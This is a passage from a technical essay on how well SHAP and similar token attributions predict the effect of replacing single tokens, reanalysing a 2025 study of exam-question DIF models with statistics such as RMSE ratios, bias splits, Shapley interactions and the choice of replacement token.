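RMSE is in the same unit as the model's output, so readers cannot directly compare the RMSEs of the continuous and categorical models. Converting all the DIF values to a unit ten times smaller would multiply the continuous model's RMSE by ten and leave the correlation unchanged.

Forecasters have long made the mistake of comparing RMSEs across scales, where series with large numbers can dominate the comparison. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) describe a survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods across many data series.

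A benchmark forecast solves the problem of units. Mincer and Zarnowitz divide the MSE of a forecast by the MSE of a cheap alternative, so that a ratio below 1 means the forecast is better than the alternative. The simplest alternative in economics is to predict that nothing will change. The equivalent here is to predict that replacing the token leaves the output where it was. The error of that forecast is Δ itself, so the ratio is

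RMSE ratio = √[ Σ(Δᵢ − φᵢ)² / Σ Δᵢ² ]

This ratio has no unit, so it can be compared between models. It is 0.47 in the scattered case, 0.73 in the shifted case and exactly 1 in the halved case. In the halved case, every attribution is twice the real effect, so the attributions predict output changes no better than assuming no change, even though the correlation is 1. If every attribution were three times the real effect, the ratio would be 2.

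Dividing each error by its own output change would be a worse solution. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that percentage errors are infinite or undefined when the outcome is zero and extremely large when it is close to zero. Replacing a token often changes the output very little, so a few texts with tiny changes could determine most of the average. Hyndman and Koehler instead divide the errors by the average absolute error of a naive forecast. For this test, that would mean dividing the average of |Δ − φ| by the average of |Δ|. This ratio also gives less weight to a few very large errors than the RMSE ratio does.

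A ratio below 1 is easy to achieve for tokens chosen because they seem influential. A harder benchmark is to predict, for every token, the average Δ from a separate set of texts. Attributions can beat this benchmark only if they show which replacements matter more than others.

### Reanalysing the 2025 results

The MSE split shows how much of each error in the results of Maeda and Lu comes from bias. Their r, RMSE and bias also set an upper limit on Lin's coefficient, because for a given r and standard deviation of the error, s_e, the product s_φ s_Δ cannot exceed s_e² / [2(1 − r)]. The product reaches this value when φ and Δ have equal standard deviations.

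| Model | Token replaced | r | Standard deviation of error | Share of MSE from bias | Highest possible ρ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | favouring male students | 0.28 | 0.080 | 38% | 0.19 |
| Continuous | favouring female students | 0.90 | 0.045 | 28% | 0.87 |
| Categorical | favouring female students | 0.95 | 0.011 | 7% | 0.95 |

The table omits the categorical model's male-favouring tokens because it is unclear whether their bias and RMSE used the flipped sign. If they did, the standard deviation of the error is 0.024 and ρ_c is at most 0.68.

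Most of the continuous model's MSE is variance, though bias accounts for a substantial part. For male-favouring tokens, correcting for the average error would lower the RMSE only from 0.102 to 0.080. For female-favouring tokens, the limits of agreement run from about −0.06 to 0.12. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread at every φ, replacing a token with an attribution of 0.10 could change the output by 0.04 to 0.22, even though r is 0.90. That range is wide for estimating the effect of one word, but it matters less for judging whether changing the word could bring a question with a DIF of 1.5 below the review threshold of 1, since no value in the range is large enough.

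The published figures do not determine the slope. For female-favouring tokens in the continuous model, the correlation of 0.90 and the error standard deviation of 0.045 are compatible with all of these combinations:

| Slope of Δ on φ | s_φ | s_Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.072 |

The attributions may therefore exaggerate the differences between tokens twofold, understate them twofold or get them right.

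#### A common shift and an overstatement

The continuous model has positive biases at both ends, 0.063 for male-favouring tokens and 0.028 for female-favouring ones. Suppose that every replacement adds the same shift s to Δ, and that the attributions at both ends are too large in size by the same average amount o. For female-favouring tokens, φ is positive, so an overstatement makes Δ − φ smaller. For male-favouring tokens, φ is negative, so an overstatement makes Δ − φ larger. This gives two equations:

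s − o = 0.028

s + o = 0.063

Adding them gives s = 0.0455, and subtracting them gives o = 0.0175. On this reading, replacing any token lowers the predicted DIF by about 0.046, in addition to that token's own effect, and the extreme attributions are about 0.018 too large. The 0.046 shift is more than twice the standard deviation of all the model's token attributions (0.020).

This calculation assumes that the overstatement is equal at both ends. Without that assumption, the two biases cannot determine both the shift and a separate overstatement for each end. If only the male-favouring attributions are overstated, the shift is 0.028, and if only the female-favouring ones are, it is 0.063. The overstatement is 0.035 in either case. There may also be no shift, with errors in the attributions alone causing both biases. Replacing tokens whose attributions are near zero would settle whether there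 is a common shift, because it would appear there too. Whether the replacement token, [UNK], causes such a shift is a separate question.

#### The missing average attribution

Maeda and Lu do not report the average φ of the replaced tokens, and without it the average direction of the output change is unknown for male-favouring tokens in the continuous model. Since the bias is Δ̄ − φ̄, the average output change is

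Δ̄ = φ̄ + 0.063

Replacing a male-favouring token should raise the predicted DIF, which makes Δ negative. If φ̄ is −0.15, Δ̄ is −0.087, so the replacements shift the predicted DIF in the expected direction on average. If φ̄ is −0.03, Δ̄ is +0.033, so replacing tokens that supposedly favour male students makes the questions look more favourable to male students on average. The direction changes at φ̄ = −0.063.

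The other published figures do not show whether the average is above or below −0.063. The questions average 124 tokens. If the attributions were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.020, the lowest of 124 would average about −0.052, and Δ̄ would be slightly positive. But their distribution is far from normal, and the true average could lie well to either side. The problem does not arise for female-favouring tokens. Their average φ is positive and the bias adds to it, so the average output change is positive, as it should be.

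The same missing number determines whether the male-favouring attributions are better than a forecast of no change. In Mincer and Zarnowitz's split, the scatter term (1 − r²) s_Δ² cannot exceed the variance of the error, so with r = 0.28 and an error standard deviation of 0.080, s_Δ is at most 0.084. The no-change forecast has an MSE of s_Δ² + Δ̄², which must exceed 0.102² for the attributions to be more accurate. Δ̄ must therefore be at least 0.058 away from zero. Given the bias, φ̄ must then be either below about −0.12 or almost exactly zero, and a value that close to zero is implausible for the lowest attribution in each question.

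An average of −0.12 would be six standard deviations of all token attributions below zero. A distribution this uneven could have such an average, but if the true average is closer to zero, these attributions predicted the output changes less accurately than assuming that replacing the token has no effect. The same model's female-favouring attributions were more accurate than that assumption, unless they exaggerate the differences between tokens more than twofold.

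### What happens when the test uses only extreme tokens

The test selects tokens by their attributions, which affects the results in several ways.

#### Regression to the mean

If two quantities correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) illustrates this with 200 simulated people who each have two scores, correlated at 0.28. The quarter of people with the highest values on one score averaged 1.22 standard deviations above the mean on that score, but only about 0.33 above the mean on the other. When both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their means, the expected value of one is the correlation r times the value of the other.

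For attributions, this means the highest φ in a text will often be too high. Suppose that across all tokens φ and Δ both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, with a correlation of 0.8. A token with an attribution of 0.10 is five standard deviations above the mean, so its expected output change is four standard deviations, or 0.08. Likewise, a token at −0.10 has an expected change of −0.08. The attributions have no bias across all tokens, but a test of only the extremes would show an overstatement of 0.02 at both ends. The 0.018 in the reanalysis could have arisen this way.

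Regression to the mean can occur even if a trained model and its attributions involve no luck, unlike an exam score that was high partly because the student had a good day. It only requires that φ and Δ differ for some reason, such as interactions between tokens. Picking the largest φ then favours tokens for which that reason raised φ.

The output changes can still be larger than the attributions when there is regression to the mean. In *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments*, Miron, Woody and colleagues (2006) compared two ways of measuring how much a treatment changes gene activity. The second method gave larger changes than the first, especially for the genes that ranked highest on the first. Regression to the mean appeared only after they converted both sets of measurements to units of standard deviation. The positive bias for female-favouring tokens therefore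 does not rule out regression to the mean in the replacement test.

The overstatement is a real error for a question writer who always looks at the most strongly coloured word, because the writer selects words in the same way as the test. Extending the result to the rest of the text is misleading.

#### The range of the attributions

A correlation depends on how much the quantities vary in the sample. In Bland and Altman's data, the correlation between the two meters was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. It was lower in both groups because each covered a narrower range of readings, not because the meters agreed less well.

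Selecting only extreme values often narrows their range. Miron and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments with 100 genes each, in which the first and second measurements correlated at about 0.80, and checked only ten genes per experiment. When they chose the top ten, the slope was negative in 6.8% of the experiments, compared with 0.03% or less when they chose genes at random, either from the full set or within ranked groups. Correlations among the top ten were also too low on average. In a real experiment, the correlation was 0.44 for the 15 top-ranked genes and 0.78 for 14 genes spread across the ranking.

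Taking the top token from each text, unlike taking the top ten from a single list, can widen the range of attributions. Some texts have a very influential token while others have none, so the highest attributions may vary more than attributions in general. This seems to have happened with female-favouring tokens in the continuous model. If their attributions had a standard deviation of 0.020, the same as across all tokens, the published figures would imply a slope of about 2.8, which is hard to believe. With a slope of 1, the standard deviation would be 0.093.

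The spread of the attributions affects the comparison between the correlations of 0.90 and 0.28. With a slope of 1 and an error standard deviation of 0.045, the correlation is 0.90 if the attributions have a standard deviation of 0.093, but only 0.41 if it is 0.020. A narrower range of attributions could therefore explain much of the low correlation for male-favouring tokens, but not all of it, because the standard deviation of their errors is 0.080, nearly twice the 0.045 used above.

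#### A few very large values

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from rare, extreme values. It is 3 for a bell curve. For token attributions, Maeda and Lu report values of 736 and 399 for the two categorical models and 91 and 83 for the two continuous ones. They regard high kurtosis as an advantage because a question writer would have to change only a few words. They do not say which seed they used in the replacement test.

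If a small fraction p of tokens have attributions of equal magnitude, half positive and half negative, and the rest have attributions of zero, the kurtosis is 1/p. With a kurtosis of 736, all the variation would come from one token in 736, or about one token for every six questions of average length. Real attributions are less sharply divided, but a small share of the questions could still determine the correlation.

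A single point can produce a high correlation. Suppose four texts have attributions of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 and output changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth text in which both numbers are 0.30 raises it above 0.99, although the attributions are no better at predicting the other four changes. A scatter plot would show whether the correlation of 0.95 for the categorical model describes most questions or mainly the few with a very influential word.

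#### The tokens in between

Replacing only the tokens with the highest and lowest attributions gives no information about the others, including those with faint colours in the display. The test therefore cannot find a token that has an attribution near zero but a large effect on the output, like the feature in the example by Létoffé and colleagues that changes the output by 0.5 on its own.

The correlation also does not measure whether the attributions rank the words within a text correctly. When only one token is replaced per text, r compares the top word of one question with the top word of another. A writer deciding which of two words in the same sentence to change needs to know how those two words compare, and testing that requires replacing several tokens in each text.

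### Controls and better statistics

The most useful addition is to replace other tokens too, each on its own in the original text. Replacing a random token from each text gives an estimate for tokens in general. These tokens should have an average attribution close to zero, so their average Δ would show any common shift. Replacing a token from the middle of the ranking provides a similar check and also tests whether tokens with negligible attributions have negligible effects.

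Because most attributions are close to zero, tokens chosen purely at random would cover a narrow range of attributions and produce a low correlation. Miron and colleagues recommend random selection within ranked groups. For the replacement test, one could sort the tokens of each text by φ, divide them into ten groups and draw one token at random from each. With the settings in the 2025 study, SHAP needs about two model runs per token, or roughly 250 for an average question, and the ten replacements would add only ten more.

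When the replaced tokens come from across the whole range, the slope and intercept of the line Δ = a + bφ become informative. Perfect agreement means a = 0 and b = 1, and Mincer and Zarnowitz test these conditions jointly, then separately. A nonzero intercept suggests a shift, and a slope below 1 suggests that the attributions overstate differences. In the continuous model, if the two groups of replaced tokens had average attributions of −0.06 and +0.06, the line through the two average points would have an intercept of 0.046 and a slope of 0.71. The published results include everything needed for this calculation except the two average attributions.

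Bland and Altman advise against plotting the difference between two measurements against either one, because the difference will be related to that measurement even if neither instrument is at fault. They plot it against the average instead. The average suits instruments with equal status, but an attribution is a forecast, and its user knows φ before Δ. Mincer and Zarnowitz use the prediction as the explanatory variable for this reason. The plot against the average can also mislead, because according to *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (2019), it shows a trend whenever the two quantities have different variances. In the scattered case above, the errors would seem to grow with the average, although they are unrelated to φ.

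Sign agreement is the share of texts in which Δ has the predicted sign. It is easy to understand, and a few very large values cannot dominate it. Its baseline can differ from 50%. If every replacement lowers the output a little, most tokens with positive attributions will pass and many with negative ones will fail, regardless of the quality of the attributions. Replacing randomly chosen tokens in the same texts shows how often each sign occurs anyway. Correlating the ranks of φ and Δ instead of their values also limits the influence of extreme texts.

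Each figure also needs a confidence interval. Bland and Altman give the standard error of the bias as the standard deviation of the errors divided by √n. For male-favouring tokens in the continuous model, with roughly 4,200 questions, this is 0.080/√4200, or about 0.001. If the questions are independent, the bias of 0.063 is far too large to be due to sampling error.

That condition fails if the test replaces several tokens per text, because all their output changes start from the same original prediction. Treating 42,000 replacements in 4,200 texts as 42,000 independent observations would make the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole texts avoids this:

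1. Draw 4,200 texts at random from the 4,200, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the replacements from each text that is drawn, once for every time it is drawn.
3. Recalculate the correlation, slope, bias and other figures.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of each figure as its interval.

Some exam questions in the 2025 study also share a reading passage. Maeda and Lu kept these questions together when they split the data for training and testing, and the resampling should do the same. If a few texts with very large attributions determine the correlation, it will vary widely between resamples, and the interval will be wide. The interval does not account for differences between training runs, so the test should be repeated on models trained with other random seeds.

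For methods that use random samples, such as LIME, repeating the calculation on the same model shows how much the attributions vary between runs. Bland and Altman note that two measurements cannot agree well if one varies from one attempt to the next. If a second run of LIME gives the same token a noticeably different attribution, part of the replacement error comes from the sampling, and using more samples will reduce that part.

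## Why a correct attribution can differ from the effect of replacing one token

Replacement errors can remain even when SHAP calculates its values exactly and [UNK] perfectly represents a missing token. As in the soup review, this is because a Shapley value averages a token's effect over many partial versions of the text, while the replacement test measures that effect only in the full text.

The Shapley formula includes the effect that the test measures, but gives it little weight. When S contains every token except t, the weight is (M − 1)! 0! / M!, or 1/M. Questions in Maeda and Lu's data average 124 tokens, and at that length the effect in the full text gets less than 1% of the total weight. The versions with exactly ten of the other tokens together get the same weight, although hardly any of them would read like an exam question.

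### Three models with the same attributions

Suppose a model's output depends on two tokens, A and B. The output is 0 when both are absent and 1 when both are present. The models in this table differ only in their output when only one token is present.

| Model | Output with only A or only B | φ of each token | Δ of each token | Replacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
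| Either token is enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both tokens are necessary | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

In the additive model, each token adds 0.5 whether or not the other is present, so the attribution exactly predicts the change in output. When either token is enough, the first token added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each token's attribution, averaged over the two orders, is 0.5. Replacing one token changes nothing, however, because the other is still in the text. When both tokens are necessary, only the second token added raises the output, so each attribution is again 0.5, but replacing either token lowers the output from 1 to 0.

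The attributions alone are not enough to determine which of these models produced them. The difference may not show up in the bias either. In a test with equal numbers of texts of each kind, the errors of −0.5 and +0.5 would cancel, giving a bias of zero but an RMSE of 0.41.

Repeated words often resemble the model in which either token is enough. If "narrator" appears in a question and again in one of its answer options, one mention may be enough for the model to recognise that the question is about a story. Different words can also be redundant, such as "multiply" and "product" in a mathematics question. With k redundant tokens, each has an attribution of 1/k, but replacing only one of them has no effect.

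Phrases often behave like the model in which both tokens are necessary. Maeda and Lu point to "dog walks" in a question that favoured students without disabilities, perhaps because some students with disabilities cannot walk a dog. If the model responds to the phrase but to neither word alone, replacing "dog" removes the whole effect, but the attribution of "dog" is only half that effect. In a phrase of k necessary tokens, each token's attribution is 1/k of the effect of replacing it.

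Four model runs can distinguish these cases: one on the original text, one with A replaced, one with B replaced and one with both replaced. The interaction between A and B in that text is

I = Δ_A + Δ_B − Δ_AB

where Δ_AB is the output change when both are replaced. It is 0 in the additive model, −1 when either token is enough and +1 when both are necessary. With the sign reversed, this is the interaction that Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, define for a pair of features in a given context.

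Xu and colleagues consider explanations with one number per feature reliable only if the model is additive. In their example, a model predicted high demand for bicycle rentals on a dry winter day that was fairly warm for the season. According to SHAP, winter and the humidity raised the predicted demand and the temperature lowered it. Their own method puts season, humidity and temperature in one group with one attribution. Grouping A and B would likewise give the pair an attribution of 1 in all three two-token models, which correctly predicts the effect of replacing both tokens. However, their method finds groups by testing whether a pair's interaction averages zero over many contexts, so it can miss an interaction that is positive in some contexts and negative in others. Such an interaction could still affect the replacement test, which uses only one context.

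### The replacement error in longer texts

Interactions can involve more than two tokens. Let m(T) be the part of the output that appears only when every token in the group T is present, after subtracting what smaller groups within T contribute. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends. In the soup review, m is 0.02 for "very", 0.30 for "good" and 0.08 for the two together. The single-token effect includes the whole of every dividend that involves the token, while the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among its members:

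Δₜ = Σ m(T)  and  φₜ = Σ m(T) / |T|

Both sums run over all groups T that contain t. Subtracting one from the other gives the replacement error:

Δₜ − φₜ = Σ (1 − 1/|T|) × m(T)

A token's own dividend has no effect on the error, because 1 − 1/1 is zero. The error includes half of each dividend that the token shares with one other token, and three quarters of each that it shares with three others. Positive and negative dividends can cancel, so the error can be small even when tokens interact.

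The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" shows how large the error can be. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in long texts, uses it as a running example. An illustration on a conference poster by Kang and colleagues lists coefficients for words and combinations of words: −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails", −0.01 for "to", 0.37 for "impress", 0.70 for "never" with "fails", −0.53 for "never" with "impress", and 0.97 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. If these are dividends, the score for the phrase is 0.44, and the attributions and single-token effects are as follows.

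| Word | φ | Δ | Replacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −0.04 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| fails | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| to | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| impress | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Removing "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", and the score correctly falls to −0.25. Yet the attribution of "never" is slightly negative, because it acts as a negative word in many of the partial sentences. The replacement test would replace "impress", which has the highest attribution, and the effect would be about twice the predicted one. It would not replace "fails", which has the largest effect but an attribution near zero.

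### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a property that covers the removal of any number of features. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features, the attributions of the features in S add up to the output change when all of them are removed:

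Σ φₜ (over t in S) = f(all) − f(all but S)

An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if the attributions of any n features sum to the change in output when those features are removed together. When n is the total number of features, this property is local accuracy. When n is 1, each attribution equals the effect of removing that token alone, so it can be read like a regression coefficient. The token replacement test covers the n = 1 case, but only for the tokens with the most extreme attributions, and it replaces them with [UNK] instead of removing them. In the two-token models, Shapley values always satisfy Sensitivity-2 but satisfy Sensitivity-1 only when the model is additive.

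Ancona and colleagues prove that five methods, including integrated gradients, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. All five then give the same attributions. SHAP is not one of the five, but a similar limit follows for any method from the definition. If the property holds for every n, then

f(all but S) = f(all) − Σ φₜ (over t in S)

for every set S. The model's output on any partial version of the text is then the full output minus a fixed amount for each missing token, which means that the model is additive on that text. If tokens interact, no single number per token can predict the effect of every possible removal.

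Since exact agreement is rare, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two sides of the definition correlate. For each input and each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features, with n ranging from one to about 80% of the features. For the method that removes one feature at a time, the correlation was highest at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew. In an image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels this method ranked highest had a greater effect at first than removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients, but a smaller effect after about 20 removals. A method that does well on single features may therefore do less well on groups.

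One of the models tested, a very shallow network that classified film reviews, was nearly additive. All the methods agreed on it, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. For a model like this, the replacement test would also be a good way to predict the effect of changing several words.

Larger models depend more on interactions. Kang and colleagues replaced random selections of words in film reviews with [UNK] and measured how much of the variance in a sentiment model's output each explanation could predict. LIME's linear model predicted 83% of the variance for reviews of 8 to 15 words and 59% for the longest reviews. When the language model Llama 3.2 answered questions about paragraphs of text, LIME predicted only 29% to 46%. SHAP values did worse than a constant prediction for film reviews of more than 31 words. SHAP could still pass the single-token replacement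 test, because random selection replaces about half of the words at once, and SHAP values can be wrong about such heavily altered texts but right about texts with one word replaced.

### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Tokens can appear to interact simply because the output is a probability. Suppose that each of two tokens adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The tokens do not interact in log-odds, so φ and Δ are equal on that scale, but they differ when the output is a probability.

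| Base probability | Log-odds added by each token | Probability with one token | Probability with both | φ | Δ | Replacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.249 | 0.045 | −0.204 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.235 | 0.695 | 0.327 | 0.459 | +0.132 |

When the base probability is 0.50, one token alone raises it close to 1 and the other can add little, so the output behaves as if either token were enough. When the base probability is 0.04, a token adds more if the other has already raised the probability, so the output behaves as if both were necessary.

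A token's effect on a probability therefore depends on the starting point. Removing a token that is worth 1 in log-odds has these effects:

| Original probability | Probability after removal | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.017 |
| 0.71 | 0.474 | 0.236 |
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

In Maeda and Lu's categorical model, the probabilities of both DIF classes average about 0.04, so most questions are at the low end of the scale. When several tokens together raise such a low probability, replacing one of them should tend to change the output more than its attribution suggests. This is consistent with the sign of the 0.003 bias for female-favouring tokens, though merging the attributions also pushes the bias in that direction. The effect cannot explain the continuous model's errors, because that model does not output probabilities.

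Running both SHAP and the replacement test in log-odds removes this distortion. For a model with three classes, the log of the ratio between two class probabilities, such as log(P̂₃/P̂₂), works better than log-odds. It equals the difference between the two classes' scores before the network converts them to probabilities, so it is additive whenever those scores are.

Log-odds, however, magnify changes in probability that hardly matter. A fall from 0.002 to 0.0002 is about as large in log-odds as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09, but no question writer would care about the first. A few texts with tiny probabilities could then dominate the RMSE. Reporting the test results on both scales would show whether a poor result comes from the probability scale or from the way the model combines tokens.

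Flat regions also cause problems for methods that rely on the gradient at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input in the flat region, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, even though the feature accounts for the whole rise. Replacing the feature moves the input out of the flat region, so the test would reveal the mistake, with φ = 0 and Δ = 1. But if either of two tokens is enough on its own to keep the output in the flat region, replacing only one has no effect.

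### The trolley problem

Kang and colleagues applied SHAP and SPEX to a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini (the July 2024 version). In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The right answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

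Kang and colleagues replaced words in the story with [UNK] and measured the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP gave the most negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests these words contributed most to the error. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Since these words are typical of the original problem, Kang and colleagues suspect the model had overfitted to it.

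A later article, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Someone who relied on the SHAP values would have replaced only "trolley" and seen little improvement.

This is weaker evidence against the SHAP values than it seems. They describe the effect of replacing "trolley" with [UNK], which removes the word's meaning, whereas "tram" preserves most of it. The attribution could therefore accurately predict the effect of [UNK] but not that of a synonym. The article also doesn't give exact failure rates or a comparison in which four other words were changed. Changing any four words in a story that short might have helped.

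The results also do not fit a simple interaction in which all four words are necessary for the error. If they were, changing "trolley" alone should have corrected the answer. Either "tram" was close enough in meaning to preserve the interaction, or the remaining words were enough to evoke the familiar problem. Replacing each of the four words with [UNK], first separately and then together, would help decide between these explanations.

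Llama 3.2 answered the same puzzle correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. Words such as "pulling" and "lever" had the most negative SHAP values. Deleting the last sentence, a warning about the strain, raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the warning is a reason not to pull the lever. A test that replaces one word at a time cannot measure the effect of a whole sentence.

### Attributions that pass by construction

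A method can get a perfect score on the replacement test by defining a token's attribution as the effect of replacing that token alone. Ancona and colleagues call the simplest such method Occlusion-1. It sets one feature at a time to zero and records the fall in output. If it used [UNK] instead of zero, φ would equal Δ for every token, so the bias and RMSE would be 0, and the correlation would be 1 provided the attributions vary.

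In that case the test only confirms that the software works, because it repeats the calculation that produced the attributions. Occlusion-1 can get a perfect score and still summarize the model poorly. When either of two tokens is enough to produce an output of 1, Occlusion-1 gives both an attribution of zero, as if neither mattered. When both tokens are necessary, it gives each an attribution of 1, so the total is twice the output.

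The single-token effect is still the right measure for a writer who wants to know what will happen if one word changes. Calculating it for every token takes one run per token plus one for the original text, or 125 runs for a question of average length. SHAP needs more runs than this, even with its faster setting.

If the method and the test use different replacements, the method is no longer guaranteed to pass the test. Any replacement error then comes entirely from the difference between the two replacements.

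### How much agreement SHAP's partition option builds in

The attributions in the 2025 study were nearly guaranteed to pass the test because Maeda and Lu computed them using SHAP's partition option with fixed_context=1. With this setting, each attribution is the single-token effect minus a share of the interaction at every split of the tree that involves the token. These shares must be subtracted because the effects of two groups of tokens, each measured with the other present, add up to the effect of masking both groups plus their interaction.

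The option has two other settings. The table compares all three for a text of 128 tokens that the tree splits in half each time.

| Setting | Contexts in which SHAP measures each token | Weight of the context with all other tokens present |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 128 | 1/128 |
| 0 | 1, with all other tokens masked | 0 |
| 1 | 1, with all other tokens present | 1 |

The default gives the full context the same weight as an exact Shapley value does. Under fixed_context=1, other contexts affect the attribution only through the corrections. One version of SHAP's source code contains a disabled line that would have made fixed_context=1 the automatic choice for text, with the comment "we err on the side of speed for text models". The current SHAP documentation still lists all three settings.

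#### Near and distant interactions

Suppose only two tokens interact, with strength I, and the mask token and [UNK] affect the model in the same way. With fixed_context=1, the replacement error for each token is I divided by the size of the smallest group that contains both. An exact Shapley value has an error of I/2 wherever the tokens are.

| Tokens in the smallest shared group | Error with exact Shapley values | Error with fixed_context=1 |
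|---|---|---|
| 2 | I/2 | I/2 |
| 8 | I/2 | I/8 |
| 128 | I/2 | I/128 |

Suppose a word appears once in each half of a 128-token question, and either appearance is enough to raise the output by 1. Replacing one appearance leaves the output unchanged because the other remains. Exact Shapley values give each appearance 0.5, so the test records an error of −0.5. With fixed_context=1, each appearance gets only 1/128, or about 0.008, as does every irrelevant token, so the error is only about −0.008.

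The second result looks much better but is less useful to a question writer. Replacing both appearances would remove the whole effect, but the coloured display would show them as faintly as the irrelevant words. The test would probably replace some other token, so it would not reveal the problem.

Attributions match the effects of replacing single tokens less closely within phrases. SHAP's tree for text generally keeps neighbouring tokens together, so "dog" and "walks" in "dog walks" may form a group of two. The difference between a word's attribution and the effect of replacing it is then half of the two words' interaction. If the tree separates the words at an early split, the difference is much smaller. The test's result can therefore depend on where the tree divides a sentence.

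Phrases alone cannot explain the biases in the continuous model. If a phrase affects the prediction only as a whole, replacing one of its words has a larger effect than the attribution implies. That would make the bias positive for female-favouring tokens, as Maeda and Lu found, but negative for male-favouring tokens. They found a bias of +0.063 for male-favouring tokens, which would require redundant neighbouring tokens or a difference between [UNK] and the mask token.

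#### Long questions

Replacement error also arises when SHAP's budget of model runs is too small for the text, because SHAP then leaves some groups of tokens unsplit and shares each group's effect equally among its tokens. Suppose four tokens in an unsplit group have a combined effect of 0.08, all of it due to one token. Each gets an attribution of 0.02. Replacing the responsible token gives an error of +0.06, and replacing one of the others gives an error of −0.02.

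Splitting the groups with the largest effects first can miss influential tokens. A group can have a small combined effect because one token's strong positive effect cancels another's strong negative effect. If that group has not been split when the budget runs out, both tokens get attributions near zero and the test is unlikely to select either.

The default budget, enough for about 250 tokens, would have covered most questions in the 2025 study but not the longest. The code cannot show whether Maeda and Lu raised the budget or how closely the mask token matched [UNK] in their models. If the match was close, then for questions within the budget, the correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 mainly show that the corrections were small or regular enough not to disturb the single-token effects. They would not show that attributions averaged over many contexts predict the effect of replacing a word.

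Repeating the test with SHAP's default setting would provide that evidence. This would take about 15,000 runs for a question of average length but about 900 for a question of 30 tokens, so it would be practical for a sample of short questions. If the correlation stayed near 0.90, interactions would matter little for the most extreme tokens in those questions. If it fell sharply, much of the agreement in the original results probably came from the choice of setting.

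## What is put in the token's place

The replacement test can replace a token with [UNK] or something else, or delete it, and the choice can change the result. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that assigns "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful" with [UNK] lowers the probability to 97.6%, but deleting the word lowers it only to 98.6%. An attribution of 1.5 percentage points to "beautiful" would therefore match the drop with [UNK] but be three times the drop with deletion. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with [UNK] lowers the probability to 71.7%, while deleting all three lowers it to 88.0%.

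### Seven possible substitutes

| Substitute | What remains of the token | What new signal enters | Length in tokens | If the token is part of a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [UNK] | its position | a sign that an unknown word stood there | same | the other pieces stay next to [UNK] |
| [MASK] | its position | a sign that a word is hidden there | same | the other pieces may reveal the hidden one |
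| Deletion | nothing | a new sequence of words | one shorter | the other pieces may form a different word |
| Zero embedding | its position | a list of zeros that matches no word | same | the other pieces stay |
| Random token | its position | the meaning of an unrelated word | same | the pieces usually form nonsense |
| Word proposed by a language model | its position and often its grammatical role | the meaning of a likely word | may change | the language model tends to complete the same word |
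| Text from another example | its position | words typical of the task, with their own evidence | same if the borrowed text is as long | the borrowed text may cut a word in half |

Replacing "good" in "The soup was very good" with [UNK] gives "The soup was very [UNK]". The new input still indicates that a word followed "very". [UNK] was probably rare in the model's training data, because modern tokenizers split unfamiliar words into known pieces, so the model's response to [UNK] may have little to do with missing information.

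[MASK] is a more ordinary input for models such as BERT, which learned in pretraining to predict masked words. Such a model may use "very" to predict that the hidden word is an adjective like "good", so its output may fall less. For DeBERTa-v3, the model that Maeda and Lu fine-tuned, a second network filled in the masked words, and DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect which words differed from the originals. Its pretraining inputs contained the filled-in words instead of [MASK], so neither special token is an ordinary input for it.

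Deleting a token can leave a broken sentence or a normal one. "The soup was very good" becomes "The soup was very" without "good", and "The soup was good" without "very". Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, so the change in output reflects the reversal as well as the loss of a word.

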